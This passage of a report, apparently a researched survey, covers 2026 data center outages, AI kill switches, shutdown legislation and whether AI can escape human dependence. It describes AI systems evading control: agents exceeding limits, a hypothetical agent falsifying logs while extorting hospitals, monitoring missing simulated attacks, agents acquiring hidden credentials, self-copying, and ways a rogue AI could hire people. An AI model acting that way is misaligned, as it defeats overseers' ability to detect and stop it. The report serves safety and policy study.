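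The redundancy plan failed when two zones were lost, partly because the remaining zone lacked capacity. For a service to survive the loss of any one zone in three, each zone must be able to carry half the total load, so the customer pays for 150% of the computing it needs. If two zones fail, the third can still carry only half the load, and surviving that would require buying 300%. Stored data is also a problem because many databases keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when most of the copies have confirmed it, which is impossible when only one of the three is available.

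TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that losing two zones broke standard recovery plans, and notes that customers were responsible for their own backups in more distant places. Those who could move to another region recovered quickly. EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were soon running again, while the bank ADCB's app and contact center were still down. The news site, which had also lost its own website, moved to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from its office systems.

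Repairing the damage has taken far longer. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In April, a second zone also failed in Bahrain, which took that entire cloud region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also struck the Bahrain site months after the first attack.

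On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), the company had begun advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone there went down, and most left before the second failed. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, with no completion date. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

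The effect on AI systems is less clear. The US military ran Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, and Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence activity. AWS would not comment. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* specifies that the military used AWS for the unclassified version of Claude and that it did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. The Iranian statement is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that any military AI work ran in the damaged buildings.

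No leading model went down worldwide. Chan contrasts the local disruption in the Gulf with earlier AWS software faults that spread worldwide. But the disruption was a fairly mild test for AI, because the six countries of the Gulf Cooperation Council had 2.0 gigawatts of data center capacity, including ordinary business computing, and some of the region's largest AI projects were still plans. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE. By September, according to Tom's Hardware, it had not signed a lease, and officials were considering underground data centers. A strike on the sites where a developer runs most of its models could have much wider effects.

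War can also cut off a data center that hasn't been hit. Kahn notes that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If those cables were cut, a model running in Europe might still work while some of its users in Asia couldn't reach it.

### Three chatbots down on one morning

More people probably noticed the AI outages of September 3, 2026, although no one has reported an attack on a data center that day. The times below are in Pacific Time and come mainly from the companies' status pages, as reported in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

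| Service | Began | Ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at the Memphis computing center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error until 8:17; no stated cause for later errors |

Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, and outside monitoring showed about half an hour of failures. Google's public records listed no incident.

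SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that develops Grok, apologized to its users and unnamed "impacted compute partners". Elon Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not explain what went wrong in Memphis.

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for one of those partners. It agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Ji in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, and Anthropic blamed infrastructure, which would fit a single failure in Memphis. However, Anthropic did not name a supplier, and it also uses data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, so Anthropic may have moved work away from Memphis, or the problem may have been somewhere else.

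The case for including OpenAI in a shared failure is weaker. Its outage started 80 minutes after Claude's, and it identified a routing error of its own. OpenAI had also made a routing mistake in July that was unrelated to any failure at its competitors. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare reported no problem in their cloud or network services that would explain all three outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concludes that nobody has demonstrated a shared failure, although the companies might all depend on something that doesn't appear on public status pages.

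The timing alone gives some reason to suspect a connection. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, the 90-day figures imply that both would be down at the same time 0.36% × 0.6% of the time, or about three minutes every 90 days. On September 3 their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, or 93 if ChatGPT's later errors count. Overlaps of that length should happen by chance only about once every three to eight years.

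That calculation is rough. The status pages count partial failures, and outages may be more common at busy times, when several services are independently under strain. Reporters would also have noticed an overlap between almost any two major chatbots, which makes a coincidence more likely. A link between Claude and Grok through Memphis remains plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it, and the evidence for a cause common to all three services is weaker still.

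Some people suggested a domino effect, in which users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is possible. If three services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, dividing its users evenly between the other two would put each at 105%. Software that automatically repeats failed requests adds to the load. But a surge of users is unlikely to explain a routing error, and OpenAI did not cite one as the cause.

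A business that had planned to switch to another chatbot in an emergency fared much the same. Tauschek advises companies to find out which clouds, networks and login services their chosen models depend on before treating one as a backup for another. An outage can also do more damage to an agent's work than to a chat, because a person can ask the chatbot again, while an agent may have made only some of a set of changes before it lost its model.

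### How much depends on one site

The 99 major AI sites that Epoch AI counts average about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity, but some are far larger. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), SpaceX's Memphis campus has 670,000 AI chips and a computing load of 1.29 gigawatts. That load is about 6% of the 20.4-gigawatt total for all 99 sites, assuming both figures measure power the same way. Skidmore reports plans to expand Colossus 2 alone to 1.7 gigawatts, but notes that it is unclear how much of the equipment in Memphis is already operating.

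Ownership is also concentrated, partly because few companies can pay for construction on this scale. Amazon committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Even a leading developer may therefore rent from a competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the site, so a fault at one company's campus could interrupt two rival chatbots.

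These figures show where the chips are, but not how much of each chatbot's traffic they handle. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, and a developer can use one site mainly for training and another for answering questions. Users would notice within seconds if a site used for answering questions failed, but they might not notice for months if the failed site was equally large and used to train the next model.

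Spare chips aren't always easy to substitute. Constantin says SpaceX decided to rent out Colossus 1 partly because it ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. A backup data center needs software that runs on its chips, a fast enough network and spare capacity.

Developers can spread the risk. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes more capacity for running models in Europe and Asia, partly to serve customers who have to keep their data in a particular country or region. Data location requirements can reduce redundancy, though, because a customer whose data must stay in one country may not be allowed to switch to a working data center abroad.

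A model can survive the loss of a data center because the developer can load its weights onto chips elsewhere. Anthropic runs Claude with several suppliers, so it must keep copies of the weights at more than one site, unlike the data that AWS could not recover in the Gulf, which existed only in the places that failed. If Anthropic lost Colossus 1 for good, its main problem would be a shortage of chips. It used the extra capacity from Memphis to relax the usage limits on its programming tool, so it would probably have to tighten them again, and users might wait longer for answers. Claude would still be available as long as the remaining sites could reach its users and handle enough of their requests.

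## Whether companies and governments can switch an AI system off

Faults in data centers can stop AI services by accident, but stopping an AI system on purpose is harder because someone has to notice a problem, decide to act, and control every machine running the system. A kill switch is any technical or legal means of stopping a running AI system quickly. OpenAI can halt a model on its own research machines in less than a minute. US officials have no comparably fast and legal way to cut the power to a system whose operators won't or can't stop it, and nobody has a reliable way to stop one that has spread around the world.

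The question became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their intended limits in July and again in September.

### Halting a model on the developer's own machines

A powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. A company that owns the computers can instead control permission to use them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that does this across the company's research infrastructure.

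*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a running job can be cut off from its model. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test, the job's code requests an ID from Control Room. The job sends this ID with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system determines that the job should stop, it notifies Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engine then refuses all further requests from the job, so an agent that depends on the model's output can't take another step.

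OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their jobs, and a safeguard in that code could easily be lost. The halt therefore also works even if the job doesn't carry out an instruction to stop.

There is a delay because the engine handles too many requests to check permission for each one, so it stores recent permissions for a short time. A terminated job can presumably keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI says the delay is at most 35 seconds and is trying to reduce it to zero. A model that writes 1,000 words in ten seconds could write another 3,500 in 35 seconds.

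If Control Room itself breaks down, the engine refuses every request, because otherwise anyone could keep a job running by disabling Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

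A fault in Control Room can stop all the research that depends on it. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT, and a similar design there would give the public service another way to fail by accident. Raj reports that OpenAI's machines for serving customers are more centralized and already have their own systems for taking a model down.

### Noticing the problem and deciding to act

The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an order, and detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of August. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the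 activity.

Under that procedure, an hour could pass before anyone ordered a halt, and the halt itself would take about 1% of the total time. An advantage of the rule is that staff must pause the work when they are unsure. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the worst of the July incident.

In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the problem and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, more than 250 times Control Room's maximum delay. Control Room should fix the failure to stop automatically. The confusion is a problem of procedure, which OpenAI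 hopes to reduce by making shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic.

An automatic shutdown works only if monitoring detects the problem. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Even an instant kill switch connected to that monitoring would have reliably stopped only those eight. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test and reported the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the result isn't an estimate of how often its current monitoring fails in ordinary use.

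Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it added about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI has also stopped some of its work for days or weeks at a time. After the July incident, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights according to how well it does. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

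The September incident led to a second pause, covering some training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

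The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work on its own models, and will sometimes accept the expense and delay. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security measures had caused a great deal of both. But the company chose when to pause and what to exempt, and its public chatbot kept running. A competitor can also decide it doesn't need to pause. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

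### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

A developer's off switch doesn't help when the model runs on someone else's machines or the developer won't use it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines what US authorities could do if an AI system escaped its operator's control. It lists the possible responses in order, with the least precise and most costly last.

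| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem through monitoring | The developer or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the system from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has passwords, keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
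| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force other companies to cut the network connections | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, or rent out data center space | One missed connection can defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
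| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the power grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

Control Room belongs to the third step. Companies that use agents can already buy tools for the second. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or everything in a company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. Salesforce says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But such a tool can't cancel an account that the agent has opened elsewhere without anyone's knowledge. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

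The power grid matters only if the earlier steps fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned its operators' monitoring against them, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to cause all of these failures by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Multiplying the separate probabilities of failure would therefore understate the risk, as it would for the supposedly independent zones of a data center region.

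The main example is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting money from them. The agent hides this from the firm by falsifying its activity logs. The developer has no control over the machines or the modified agent.

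Data center staff could still unplug the computers, but their employer might well refuse to act on an outsider's word, because it has a contract with a paying customer whose records show nothing unusual. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They describe cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best, and find that neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly.

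The report identifies five reasons an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power, and several kinds of legal and institutional uncertainty. The machines running a model are harder to find than the sites where developers train large models. Running a model takes far less compute, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

Colgan and colleagues exclude a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They also accept that cutting power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order. Their analysis is therefore strongest for an incident serious enough to justify a shutdown but not so extreme that officials would disregard the law.

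### How long backup power lasts

Data centers are built to survive the loss of grid power. According to occamedge's *Dark Gigawatts*, capacitors in the newest servers respond within milliseconds and battery systems in less than a second, covering the gap while generators start.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, and data centers there used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a power line failure outside Washington after which data centers drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds, twice the load that switched in a similar event in 2024.

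The switch also disturbed the grid, which took 11 minutes to settle, and lights flickered as far away as Chicago. An official who abruptly disconnected a very large data center could therefore cause trouble for other electricity users while the data center kept working.

The following calculation is an illustration with assumed figures, not data from a real site. Suppose a facility draws 100 megawatts, including cooling. Its diesel generators burn 0.27 liters for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, and its tanks hold 1.3 million liters. Without deliveries, the fuel lasts

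hours = liters of fuel / (load in kilowatts × 0.27).

| Load | Fuel used per hour | Time until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 27,000 liters | 2 days |
| 50 megawatts | 13,500 liters | 4 days |
| 25 megawatts | 6,750 liters | 8 days |
| 10 megawatts | 2,700 liters | 20 days |

An AI agent can do a lot in two days. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the British testers' hardest simulated attack on a company network in just over five hours. An operator that wanted to keep one system running could also make the fuel last longer by switching off other machines. Running the whole site beyond two days would take about 20 tanker loads of fuel a day, each of 32,000 liters, and police could stop the tankers if they had the authority.

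Some sites don't need the grid at all. For most of 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had no grid connection to cut.

People on site can do better. At Amazon's damaged data center in the United Arab Emirates, firefighters shut off both the main power and the generators, which counts as a facility shutdown on the Brown ladder rather than a grid disconnection. A facility shutdown cuts off diesel and gas power as well as grid power, but someone needs to know which building to enter and have the right to shut it down.

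### Stopping a system that has spread around the world

The worst case is an AI system that has copied itself to computers in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens humanity and can survive without human maintainers, which makes it a far more capable opponent than the one in the Brown example.

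One response would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that create damaging voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, a pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna and destroy small electronic parts connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centers may be similarly shielded. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without detonating a weapon.

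A single nuclear explosion would produce an electromagnetic field above 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI. The AI might also recover from backup copies.

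Shutting down the internet would aim to keep the AI's copies from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- **Routing:** The large network companies could withdraw the information that tells traffic where to go. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names:** Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. This makes the system an easier target for a US shutdown, but stored copies of its records would keep many lookups working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
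- **Physical connections:** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables carry traffic, along with private links and satellites. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect them all in time.

None of these would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate their work.

The last response is to release specialized AI programs. One kind would spread to the computers running the rogue system and take up processing power it could otherwise use. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. Both ideas are speculative, and the new programs might also get out of control.

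Vermeer finds that none of the three is likely to be reliable. If people can identify the machines involved, he suggests that cutting power to a data center or region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. Colgan and colleagues' findings make cutting power look less dependable, at least if a government has to impose it.

Vermeer told Hall in an interview in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff was "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable." He called a global shutdown almost impossible, but thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. This makes early detection valuable, since unplugging a system works only before it has moved elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which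 it would be impossible. He argues that the impossible cases call for investment now in limiting what an AI could attack.

### Chips that stop without permission

An off switch could also be built into the hardware. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data center chips receive a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it doesn't arrive. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related "operating license" for AI chips in 2024.

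The chip would have to check that each message permitting it to run was genuine and recent. Otherwise, someone could forge a message or replay an old one. The authority could then stop a chip by withholding these messages, even if the data center's operator refused to cooperate. Backup generators wouldn't help, because the chip would still need permission to compute.

Shorter permissions stop a rogue system sooner but leave legitimate services more exposed to outages. If each permission lasted one minute, a rogue system could run for at most a minute after the authority decided to stop it, but a failure of the permission system would also shut down every legitimate service within a minute. If each lasted a day, data centers could keep running through most network outages, but a rogue system could also run for up to a day.

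Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to include the technology in every chip, and chips already in use without it would keep working. The authority would also need to know which chips were running the dangerous system, unless it was willing to stop them all. Whoever controlled the permission system could shut down a country's AI services, so the system would be an obvious target for hackers and hostile governments.

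### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu argues that current law offers no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He wanted the bill passed in 2026, but Hall reported that it was still in committee in mid-September.

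The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require these companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely.

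DHS could order any of these actions after a "covered incident". The term includes:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

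The government therefore wouldn't always have to wait for deaths or large losses. The last category is broad, however, and might cover a coding assistant that deletes a live database against instructions. The bill limits this power by requiring a proportionate response. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which could lead to a dispute if a model got out of a test and caused harm elsewhere.

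A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had carried out the order, and DHS would then verify that it had. The bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown, although DHS could presumably set one in its rules.

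Violating the emergency provisions could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is less than half the daily rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for Colossus 1, so a large company could afford the fine for some time. The government could also seek a court order.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. The bill does better for models on a developer's own machines, because it requires a working shutdown mechanism. It would do little in their example, because the mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn enough from the system to be covered, and the developer couldn't stop an agent on someone else's hardware. The emergency orders apply to covered AI companies, not to network companies or utilities. DHS might be able to close part of this gap, because it would have to update its definition of a covered company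 every year and consider how developers share their weights.

The US government has already cut off access to AI models without a kill switch law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This shows that existing powers can work quickly enough to matter when a known company controls the model and obeys the law, but not that they would work against a system that its operator had lost control of.

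President Trump has said people will "always have something to stop them", but the remark, quoted by Axios, described no particular mechanism. Others doubt that companies would use a switch even if they had one. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to, because they would lose money and competitive position in a shutdown. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, said companies need to decide in advance how they would respond. Without a policy, the people holding the switch might have to choose between an expensive false alarm and a dangerous delay before they know what has happened.

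The switch itself could also cause a disaster. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, takes this view in its title. The bill partly addresses the risk by requiring DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and by allowing slower service, restrictions on particular abilities, or a move to a backup or earlier version of the model. These milder measures depend on users having another way to do the work.

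## Whether AI systems will stay dependent on people

Shutdown tools and laws may fail, but an AI system still can't run without chips, electricity and repairs, all of which people provide. This suggests an argument that AI cannot escape human control:

1. An AI system needs working chips, electricity and repairs.
2. Only people can provide them.
3. The people who want to stop a dangerous system can cut off its supply.
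4. They will do so in time.
5. All of this will stay true as AI improves.

AI will always need hardware and energy, and today only people can supply them. But people who want to stop a particular system can't always cut off its supply, and even when they can, they may not be willing to accept the consequences. Forecasts of how long people will remain necessary differ by decades.

### What people provide today

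Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, guessed in a 2026 debate that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, gave a similar figure, but nobody has counted. The total would include miners, chip-factory technicians and power-plant crews as well as data center staff.

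In a post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how far output would fall in each major sector of the economy if people stopped working in it. She answers that it would fall by 100% in every sector. A farm's tractors and harvesters would sit idle without people, but farm output would probably also fall by well over 90% without machines. People and machines can both be indispensable at once, so a sector's growing reliance on AI doesn't mean that it relies less on people.

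How quickly people could stop a system depends on what they withhold. Cutting all power, including the backup generators, stops a data center at once. Without engineers to fix faults like OpenAI's in July 2026, a service might fail within days or weeks. Withholding new chips would take far longer to have that effect. If 10% of a system's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years. Chip makers can therefore keep a system from growing, but they can't stop it quickly.

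### Six properties that make a system hard to stop

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked a visiting AI researcher whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The researcher's reply became *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about "un-unpluggability". The essay lists six properties that make a system hard to shut down, with examples from outside AI.

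| Property | Why it makes a system hard to stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It becomes powerful before anyone can react | A flash flood |
| Imperceptibility | People notice its power or its harmful aims too late | A coup involving treachery |
| Robustness | It has no single part whose failure stops the whole | An ant colony |
| Dependence | Stopping it harms people who rely on it | A large bank |
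| Defense | It can strike back, or deter people from trying | An army |
| Expansionism | It grows or copies itself | An invasive weed |

A system can have these properties without wanting to survive, as the flood and the weed show. One of them may be enough if it is strong. Expansionism often produces others. Something that keeps doubling goes unnoticed while it is small and then grows too fast to contain, and many scattered copies have no single point of failure.

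The examples show that each property can defeat people's efforts, but not that AI systems have these properties. Some systems already do to a degree. Developers deliberately make their systems robust, as Anthropic does by running Claude in several companies' data centers. This makes Claude harder for an outsider to stop, but Anthropic can still withdraw it from all of them. The simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitoring missed are a limited example of imperceptibility.

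Copying more directly challenges the claim that people can cut off a system's supply. People already spread open-weight models by downloading them, and Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports a laboratory prototype of a virus that runs its own AI models on the computers it infects. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto, explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that defenders would have to stop every copy of such a program at once, on every device. AI systems that gain power too fast for anyone to respond, or that defend themselves with weapons, are still forecasts.

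### Obtaining human labor

The argument also relies on AI systems depending on people in general, but control requires them to depend on a particular overseer, such as the developer or a government. A system that escaped its overseer's control might get what it needs from people who don't know it escaped, as a fugitive can buy food and shelter from people who know nothing about the crime.

AI systems can already employ people on a small scale, as Luna has done at Andon Labs' San Francisco store. Andon Labs owns the money and can shut Luna down, whereas an escaped system would need its own funds and a way to hide their source. Luna's losses suggest that such a system might struggle to earn money honestly. It could try theft or extortion, or persuade people that they are working for a legitimate employer or a good cause.

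A skilled enough AI system could direct untrained workers. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labor will come before fully autonomous factories, because it requires better thinking but no new machines. The paper estimates that such labor could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. This forecast is about economic growth under advanced AI, but a system that had escaped its overseer could use the same method.

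Cotra thinks the number of people needed to keep an AI system going is crucial. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because a modern economy needs people in so many places. For example, someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables.

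Lee's point is reassuring only if those workers would refuse to help. Most of them wouldn't have to take the system's side or even know that it existed, since a mine sells ore to whoever pays for it and a power plant supplies a whole city. A rogue system would need knowing help from far fewer people, such as someone willing to rent it a building under a false name. It would still depend on people, though no longer on its original overseer. But buying labor would expose it to discovery, because every payment leaves a record and every helper might go to the police.

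AI systems might still depend on people even after a successful takeover. A January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence describes as plausible a world in which AI systems are firmly in control but people still perform key physical tasks for them.

### Mutual dependence and the cost of switching off

The more hospitals, companies and governments use AI, the more switching it off would harm them. Papernot argues that this will make it harder to stop a dangerous system by cutting off its computing power, because legitimate services would "also grind to a stop". He calls the costs and drawbacks "enormous". Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told the same news agency that this growing dependence is a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own.

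A simple calculation shows how dependence delays a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown would certainly prevent the feared damage. It is then worth the cost when

probability of the damage > cost of the shutdown / size of the damage.

If the damage would be $100 billion and the shutdown costs $1 billion, officials should act once the probability of that damage exceeds 1%. If businesses come to rely on the system and the shutdown costs $20 billion, the probability has to exceed 20%. Early warning signs may not justify an estimate that high, so officials would wait longer, and the system might become harder to stop in the meantime.

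People and AI systems also differ in how long they can go without each other. A hospital that loses the software it uses to read scans needs a replacement within hours, while a model's weights can sit on a disk for a year without loss.

The people in charge may hesitate to shut down an AI system even when doing so would benefit society overall. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that a shutdown harms particular people, such as customers, employees and shareholders, while the benefit of avoiding an uncertain disaster is spread across everyone. The essay compares this with November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure. The comparison is loose because the board never gave a compelling public reason for the firing, and clear evidence of danger might have allowed its decision to stand.

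*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies whose models planned to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are only a partial counterexample, because ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

People can still cope with short interruptions like the chatbot outages of September 2026, when users mostly had to wait or do the work another way. A long shutdown of every AI system would be much worse, and nobody has tested one. Some of the resistance to a shutdown might also be emotional. *Can't we just unplug it?* warns against letting people come to see AI systems as friends or partners, because they may then oppose a shutdown for the system's sake.

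Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of control in which people rely on AI for years, lose the skills to manage without it and let oversight decay. This could happen even if no AI system is hostile. He recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for an emergency shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one. In the calculation above, these preparations reduce the harm a shutdown would cause and therefore lower the probability needed to justify it.

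### How soon machines could do the work

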